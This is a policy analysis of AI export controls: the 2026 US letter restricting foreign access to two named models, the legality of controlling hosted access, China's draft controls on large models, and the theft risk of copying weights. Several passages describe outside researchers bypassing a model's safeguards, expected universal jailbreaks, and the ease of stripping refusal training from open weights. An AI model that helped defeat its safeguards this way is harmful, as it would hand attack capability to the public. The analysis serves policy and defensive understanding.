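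The formal notice took 18 months. In the meantime, entry 4E091 remained in the regulations, and according to Morrison Foerster it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid, particularly those that had written the Bureau's earlier guidance into law. The Bureau removed the entry on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the new chip licences for Malaysia and four other countries. The Bureau wrote in that notice that "the AI Diffusion Rule has never been enforced." It kept a few of the rule's provisions on chips, including an exception for manufacturing them, but none on weights.

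The exemptions were therefore never tested in practice. No laboratory had to find out the cost of bringing a foreign data centre up to AIA's standard, or whether its American staff could work with colleagues abroad under the waiver. The Bureau never had to defend a figure for the compute needed to match the best open model. Companies with a closed model just above that figure would have had good reason to dispute it.

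## What happened when the US controlled two named AI models by letter?

The United States first enforced an export control on AI models in June 2026, without using the rule it had written for that purpose. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted organisations from part of the control, and on 30 June he withdrew the entire control.

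The 2025 rule had covered weights but not hosted access. The June letter covered people who used the models over the internet and never received a file. Lawyers disagree about whether the government may restrict this kind of access.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic built it to block requests related to hacking and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme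 in early June.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A way around Fable 5's safeguards could therefore give the public some of the abilities the company had tried to reserve for defenders. Within days of the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of these safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had reason to take the report seriously.

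### The letter of 12 June

The letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for exports that did not need one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent many of these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, and that they often come before public restrictions. This one applied to everyone in the world except US citizens and permanent residents, including foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

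Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that Anthropic would have to apply for individual licences. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' account of the letter in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The letter took effect immediately and contained no exemptions. Under its terms, Americans in the US could keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login, and a single business account may serve employees from a dozen countries. The company turned both models off for everyone that night and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

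The control covered only foreigners, but it worked as a total ban because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A grace period would have given Anthropic time to build a nationality check. An exemption for organisations that already knew their users' nationalities, such as banks and government contractors, could have kept some customers connected in the meantime.

Anthropic's foreign staff also needed an exemption from the start. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The 2025 rule had waived its licence requirement for permanent employees, but the letter seems not to have included that waiver.

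After the shutdown, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Such controls would make another letter less disruptive, but a company would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people who use its models only for routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

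### Was there good reason for the ban?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. One official told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official told Politico that officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

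The official who spoke to Axios expected the ban to last only until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps a few weeks.

Anthropic thought the letter was a misunderstanding. It said the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. It later tested several of those models on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had shown how an attack would work. All of them, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

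If Anthropic's comparison is right, the ban kept very little from attackers, at least judging by the Amazon findings. The comparison does not settle whether someone could have found a more serious bypass. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually discover "universal" methods, which remove safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks at once. Officials could reasonably have treated a small failure three days after launch as a warning.

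That reasoning also applies to other companies' strongest models, but Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Some observers suspected that the letter was meant to punish the company. The control's short duration counts against that explanation, since a government that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have prolonged the talks much further.

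### The list of trusted partners

On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. It dropped the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that this named-party exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

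American companies needed an exemption from a control on foreigners because they had foreign staff and overseas offices. The letter cleared each organisation together with its foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to check anyone's nationality. It only had to know which organisation held the account, which it usually knows for business customers.

Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under control, which produced some strange results.

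| User | Mythos 5, 12 to 26 June | Mythos 5, 26 to 30 June | Fable 5, 12 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in the US whose employer was not on the list | No licence needed, but switched off | No licence needed, but not offered | No licence needed, but switched off |
| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | Licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
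| Company in an allied country | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

A Canadian engineer at a listed power company could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, at work but could not use Fable 5, the safer one, at home. This makes some sense if officials trusted the organisations but not the safeguards. It is harder to see why Anthropic's foreign staff could work on Mythos 5 but apparently not on Fable 5's safeguards, which were the subject of the dispute.

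Lutnick based the exemption on a finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", after his department evaluated the "diversion risks". He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes these passages and adds that the letter gave no further details of the commitment. It is unclear whether the safeguards were technical changes to the model, limits on the listed customers or something else.

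The public knows the letter's wording because journalists obtained copies. The government did not announce which organisations were in the annex or how it had chosen them, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies would get access. A hospital network that had lost Mythos would have had no criteria to meet and no way to apply for access. The Emirati list that the Bureau of Industry and Security published two weeks later was much better in this respect, because it named companies in a regulation and gave others a way to ask to join.

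The listed organisations did not get much certainty either, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A bank that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its systems could therefore have lost access again overnight.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on the same day, at first only to selected partners that the US government had approved. OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request, and there are no reports of a letter like Anthropic's. The effect was similar to that of the annex, but there was no formal control that a customer could challenge in court. According to Axios, OpenAI said this kind of government review was not sustainable.

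### Allies on the outside

The annex listed only US institutions, so allied governments and companies stayed cut off when American ones began to regain access. Axios wrote that losing the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users got no exemption.

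Semafor reported that American officials were worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to an organisation with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms provider. That might justify leaving one company off the list, but it does not explain why every company in Britain, Japan and Germany was left off. Officials may have started with the organisations they knew best.

The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) complained that the government had treated a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo as if they were as dangerous as users in China or Iran. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thought the control might have been disproportionate but should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans also lost the models on 12 June, which supports this reading.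 The annex is harder to reconcile with it, because the government then chose to readmit only Americans.

A list of favoured countries would have been an obvious remedy. The 2025 rule had such a list for model weights and did not restrict hosted access. An allied company therefore had less access under the 2026 letter than it would have had under the 2025 rule, which the same administration had called too burdensome.

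### The withdrawal

Lutnick announced on 30 June that nobody needed a licence for either model any more, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic had made at least one technical change. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought so highly of the earlier safeguards, the new classifier is unlikely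 to have been the whole reason for the withdrawal.

The company also publicly committed to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of these commitments continued existing work, and neither side said whether Lutnick had made any of them a condition.

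Members of Project Glasswing outside the annex still had to wait for access to Mythos 5. In its statement of 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to expand access among its other American and international partners. The company was seeking the government's agreement even though the law no longer required a licence for these partners.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

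The letter of 12 June cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, under the dual-use regulations, lets the Bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

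In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Bureau a factual basis for its concern about such services. But the firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of their country or intended use of the model.

A more basic problem is that both powers concern exports, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might control.

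Model weights are the easiest case because the file is clearly technology. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so a control on them would have affected foreign employees who handle the file, not people who only type questions into Fable 5.

The government could instead treat a model's answers as the export. Under US law, technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a listed hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models, not their answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

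Under the Bureau's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which companies still rely, remote use of software is not an export unless the user receives source code or technology. The Bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that a person who could access technology has not received it until it is revealed to them. A Fable 5 user sees a reply on a screen, which does not reveal the weights or the code.

The government's best answer is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The argument is that if enough access yields a rough copy, giving access amounts to handing over the technology.

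The Harvard essay responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A patient engineer can work back from object code to source code, but US law does not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. It would be strange to treat laborious copying as decisive for AI models when it is not for other programs. The comparison is imperfect, because a laboratory can automate distillation and does not need to recover the original weights to benefit from it.

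Another possible difficulty for the government is that US export rules do not apply to published software. The essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked this exclusion for technology that was already widely available. To show that there was an export, the government would have to argue that letting someone use Fable 5 counts as releasing it to them. By that reasoning, Anthropic had released it to anyone who wanted an account, which begins to look like publication. The exclusion would not have helped with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to invited organisations.

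Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. Based on the text, the critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, and the government has a reasonable argument about employees who handle the weights.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering a bill that would settle much of this. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Bureau license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. Officials would first have to determine that the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US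 House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

The bill's supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill as a way to close that loophole. But the wording covers more than chips, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the bill could also affect how the Bureau treats access to AI models. The Senate's version contains clarifications meant to spare low-risk software services. The Senate had not passed the bill by late June, when FDD Action published its endorsement.

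Critics of the letter cited the bill as evidence that the Bureau lacked the power, since Congress would hardly need to grant it otherwise. The argument is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. IAPS, for instance, describes the bill as clarifying the Bureau's authority over cloud services.

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software startup, sued the government in Washington on 23 June to challenge the order. It had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claims that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which another US law protects from some economic restrictions. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked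 a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

The annex did not help Legion, because it covered only Mythos 5, but the withdrawal did. The case was still pending when Mayer Brown described it on 30 June, but by the end of that day the order Legion wanted cancelled no longer existed. The government could now argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion's best reply would be that Lutnick could send the same letter again and has not conceded that the first one was unlawful. The suit may well end without deciding whether hosted access is an export.

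### Letters and rules

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, defended the June letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is-informed" letter. So the government could impose a worldwide licence requirement with less consultation than it might need to grant one customer a licence.

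Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member, asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He told the committee the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such work. The government has not published an assessment from before 12 June, so his account is hard to check.

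Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. The main advantage of letters is speed. An ordinary rule can take months, so it would be of little use against a model that foreign intelligence services were already exploiting. Speed explains why the control began with a letter, but not why officials also used a private letter for the exemption of 26 June, which they had two weeks to prepare.

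Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" under this order. The order explicitly avoids licensing, but Kessler reminded companies that the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. Developers may feel pressure to take part after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models for more than two weeks.

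Mayer Brown suggested that the Bureau could be more open by publishing the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer could check its own models against them. The Bureau could do this through 0Y521, a holding category on its control list for items that it wants to control before it has agreed on a permanent entry.

BIS's November rule on remote access did not take up this idea. BIS describes the rule as being about access to advanced chips and servers.

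## How would China's draft exempt open models and hosted access?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the country's most capable AI models. Unlike the American letters of June, the proposal would not restrict hosted access, so foreigners could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet. The developer would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. It would also need one to publish a new model's weights, though the government promises to grant this licence almost automatically.

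The two ministries made the proposal in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. A spokesperson explained most of the exemptions in the commerce ministry's answers to reporters the same day.

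Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue lists as "prohibited", and they need a licence to export those it lists as "restricted". They can export other technologies freely once they have registered the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The draft lists 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones.

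### Which models would need a licence?

The draft restricts any large model that meets at least one of three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, lists them: the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026) describes the restricted item as the "core technology" of such models. This must include the weights, because the ministry treats installing a restricted model abroad as a technology export, and nobody can install a model without its weights. It presumably also includes unpublished source code and training methods.

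The compute test uses the same threshold as the US rule of January 2025. The size test can cover models trained with far less compute, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. For example, a model might have 2 trillion parameters but use 50 billion for each word. Training it on 30 trillion words would take about 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

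The ranking test's cutoff rises as models improve. A model that needs a licence in March might not need one in September if ten better models have come out and it exceeds neither of the other thresholds. But rankings differ, so a developer whose model is eighth on one and fourteenth on another may not know whether the model needs a licence. The United States also used benchmark rankings in 2025, but to release closed models from control once open ones had caught up.

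Rong lists three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. Token Runner is more cautious, noting that the ministry has not named any models.

Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft prohibits exports of large models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category of data, and restricts exports of models trained on "important data". Both rules apply regardless of the model's size. The draft also prohibits exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. US controls on hacking tools don't cover programs that only find vulnerabilities, so the Chinese draft is stricter in this respect.

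### The exemptions, from strongest to weakest

The table shows how the draft would treat a Chinese company with a restricted model.

| What the company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Send someone abroad a copy of weights that are already public | Outside the control |
| Let foreigners use the model through an app, a website or their own software | Not an export of large-model technology |
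| Put a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export of large-model technology |
| Publish the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but can be automatic |
| Install the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

According to the spokesperson, the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners with hosted access receive only answers. The US government had argued in June that giving foreigners hosted access could be an export.

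Hosted access can still involve sending the weights abroad. A Chinese company that wants to give Brazilian customers quick replies may serve them from a data centre in São Paulo, and must first copy the weights there. The ministry counts this as local deployment, which it controls, but it will consider an automatic licence if the company uses its own overseas cloud, or in other cases where the risk is "relatively controllable". A company that rents servers from a foreign provider would have to persuade officials that its risk meets that standard.

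This resembles an American headquarters test, because both governments find it easier to trust their own companies abroad. The 2025 US rule also set security conditions for the data centre. The Chinese ministry mentions none in its answers, although a thief could copy the weights from a Chinese-owned data centre in São Paulo as easily as from a Brazilian-owned one.

The exclusion for lightweight use on devices is harder to reconcile with the ministry's test, since the weights leave China with the phone. Officials probably assume that a model small enough to run on a phone is too weak to worry about. They may be right for now, but they gave no size limit.

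The exclusions for hosted access and devices also mention only restricted models, so a company whose model was trained on core data can't assume it may sell access to foreigners.

Besides open releases and a company's own cloud, automatic licences would cover several activities that the ministry lists: computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, having chips made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Whether a licence is automatic also depends on ownership. A Chinese company could get an automatic licence for its own computing centre in Malaysia, but according to Rong it would need to apply for a licence to sell a foreign buyer the complete plans for a centre with 10,000 AI chips.

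The ministry's vaguest promise is "more convenience and support" for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization that need technology for training, sharing and rule-making. It doesn't explain whether they would need no licence, get one faster or only get help applying. The Shanghai-based organization had 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

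The extra help for members of the organisation comes close to a favoured-country list, which is awkward for the draft's defenders. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, criticises the United States for treating countries differently and dividing the world into camps. It claims that China instead controls the act of exporting, but it also lists the extra help for members.

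### Published models and models about to be published

The strongest exemption covers technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means, but not the release itself. If a laboratory in Beijing finished a model with 3 trillion parameters, it would need an automatic licence to post the weights. Once they were public, it could email the same file to a customer in Germany without a licence. The 2025 US rule did not require a licence before publication.

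Much of the early discussion missed half of this. On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, asked whether it meant the end of large open-source Chinese models. That worry would make sense if new releases needed an ordinary licence. Five days later, Rong correctly explained that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would escape the control, but didn't mention that their successors would need a licence before release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarised both points correctly in one sentence on the first evening.

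Publishing a closed model would be much easier than selling it privately. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion for public technology doesn't cover it. If a Malaysian hospital wanted to run the model on its own machines to keep patient records private, Baidu would have to apply for an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. But Baidu could publish the weights under an automatic licence, and then anyone, including the hospital, could download them. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source, so it may not mind this result, but it is a strange one if officials are worried about who gets the model.

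A laboratory that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training methods secret would presumably still need a licence to sell those methods to a foreign partner. The ministry hasn't explained how it would treat a private model that a company makes by training a published one further. The US rule set a numerical limit for such models, so companies could tell how it applied to them.

### Can officials refuse an automatic licence?

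The ministry says automatic licensing will "basically" let companies export as soon as they report. For most applicants, this may differ from a full exemption only in requiring a form and a short wait. But the government would know about every large open release beforehand, and which company was behind it.

Advance notice matters because nobody can recall weights after publication. Under a scope exclusion, officials might learn about a dangerous model at the same time as everyone else. With an application, they could ask questions, delay the licence or decide that the model belongs in a prohibited category, such as models trained on core data. The word "basically" suggests they don't intend to approve everything at once. The ministry hasn't published the grounds on which it might refuse a licence.

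But if officials really approve releases within a day, they won't have time to test a model for hacking ability. They could stop only a model they already had doubts about, perhaps because they had talked to the developer or seen an earlier version.

This power could have an effect even if the government rarely used it. A laboratory worried about it might leave out a capability or keep its model closed, and neither decision would appear in the licensing figures.

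### The registration duty already in force

The licence requirements are only proposals, but since 16 October companies have had to register on the commerce ministry's website before exporting any technology covered by the draft. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. They must also register exports that had started but not finished by that date.

Under MOFCOM's list, a company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad (for example, by selling a patent), if it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or if a foreign entity is about to become the owner or actual controller of technology in China. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice.

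The last of these would apply to deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a start-up that developed its AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced that December that it would pay between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. Rong thinks the case was a major reason for the new controls.

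The form has fields for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. An open release has no particular recipient or destination, so it doesn't fit the form very well. The duty still covers an open release, because the developer gives people abroad permission to use the model.

Late on 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an English version in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese post does not mention officials granting any rights, although the English wording suggests approval. As Token Runner stresses, registration is not a licence. Foreigners were using DeepSeek's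 models well before this (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

MiniMax confirmed its part the next day, telling the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several models, some recently released and some still to come, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Eastmoney's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares had closed up more than 16 per cent that day. The company made its announcement in the evening, so investors can't have been reacting to it, though they may well have seen the previous night's post.

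Two companies registered within a week, which is a good sign for developers but doesn't show how quickly officials would issue automatic licences. Officials didn't have to approve the registrations, and they had good reason to deal quickly with two famous companies while the press was asking whether China was becoming more closed. A small laboratory that applies next year may wait longer.

The interim rules also give companies a reason to release large models soon. If a developer registers and releases a model now, it will already be public when the licence requirement begins. Read literally, the announcement lets a company register and then export something the ministries plan to prohibit, although few companies would want to try this.

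### Reactions, and what remains undecided

The draft is milder than some observers had feared. Officials had held closed-door talks since June, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control but had not decided how to balance them. Automatic licences for open releases seem intended to provide both. The government can keep the licences automatic while it favours open models, and start scrutinising applications if its position changes.

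Developers have said little in public. At a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Society, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng, who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adopted many of the companies' suggestions and that people now wanted clearer operating guidance. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in presenting the consultation as a success, but the request for guidance is believable because the ministry left many questions about rankings, devices and rented servers unanswered.

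Outside China, analysts paid more attention to trade. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautioned against reading an export control as a ban. Wendy Cutler, a senior vice president at the Asia Society Policy Institute, thought the draft showed that the trade truce with the United States was fragile, and warned that Washington might retaliate. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, noted that the registration duty applies to investments and takeovers as well as ordinary technology sales.

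The public comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries invited comments on both the exemptions and the thresholds, so either could still change. They set no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty continues until it takes effect.

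## Which exemption designs could work for model weights?

Most exemptions for surveillance tools depend on trust in a country or a customer, so they need extra conditions before they suit model weights. A government that licenses spyware mainly has to judge what the buyer will do with it, but with weights it also has to judge who might steal them from the buyer. A well-meaning hospital with poor security could be a riskier recipient than a less trusted company with strong security.

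### What sets weights apart from a spyware system

A police force that buys spyware still depends on the seller after the sale. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits, so the seller has to keep finding new ones, and a system that no longer gets updates gradually stops working. Governments can use that dependence to hold buyers to their promises, as Israel did when it reserved the power to shut down the systems of buyers that broke them.

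Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without the developer. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the developer can't recall the copies. The research organisation RAND warned in a 2024 report that stealing the weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model.

The holder can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, it didn't have to retrain the model, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when testers asked again.

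Running a large model takes expensive machines. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). That is far too much for a home computer, but the compressed file fits in the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. The US data-centre rule of November 2026 applies only above roughly 760 such chips, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting enough to run a copy. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics chip also match the best AI within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

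A provider that hosts a model can still cut off access to it, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models worldwide in June 2026. No government could have switched them off if other people had already had the weights on their own machines.

### What each extra copy adds to the risk

An exemption for weights usually means more copies in more places. The following numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of real security.

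Suppose each site that holds a copy of the weights has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in any year, independently of the other sites. The chance that 20 sites all avoid theft for a year is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the yearly chance of theft at each site and n is the number of sites.

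| Assumed yearly chance of theft per site | 5 sites | 20 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

Keeping copies for longer raises the risk in the same way as adding sites. Twenty sites that each keep a copy for five years run the same 63 per cent risk as 100 sites that each keep one for a year. A government can therefore reduce the risk by allowing fewer copies, requiring better security or making recipients delete theirs sooner.

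The risks at real sites are not independent. If all the sites run the same software, and each site's 1 per cent risk of theft comes entirely from a possible flaw in it, thieves can get into either every site or none. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 per cent, however many sites there are. If half of each site's risk comes from shared software and half from its own staff and building, the chance of at least one theft across 20 sites is about 10 per cent.

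If the risk at each site stays the same, shared weaknesses lower the chance of at least one theft. That helps with weights, because one theft can do about as much damage as twenty. But a flaw that opens 20 sites is worth much more to an attacker than a flaw that opens one, so intelligence services would probably spend more on finding it, and the 1 per cent risk at each site would rise.

Uneven security slightly raises the overall risk of theft and also shows where to spend money. If 19 sites have a risk of 0.1 per cent each and one careless site has a risk of 18.1 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one theft is nearly 20 per cent. Closing the careless site reduces that chance to about 2 per cent. An attacker who can tell which site is careless will also go there first, so a minimum standard for every site does more good than a high average.

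### How long does a closed model stay ahead?

A control on a closed model's weights does little good once an equally capable model is free to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

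The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models released in March (157) and April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

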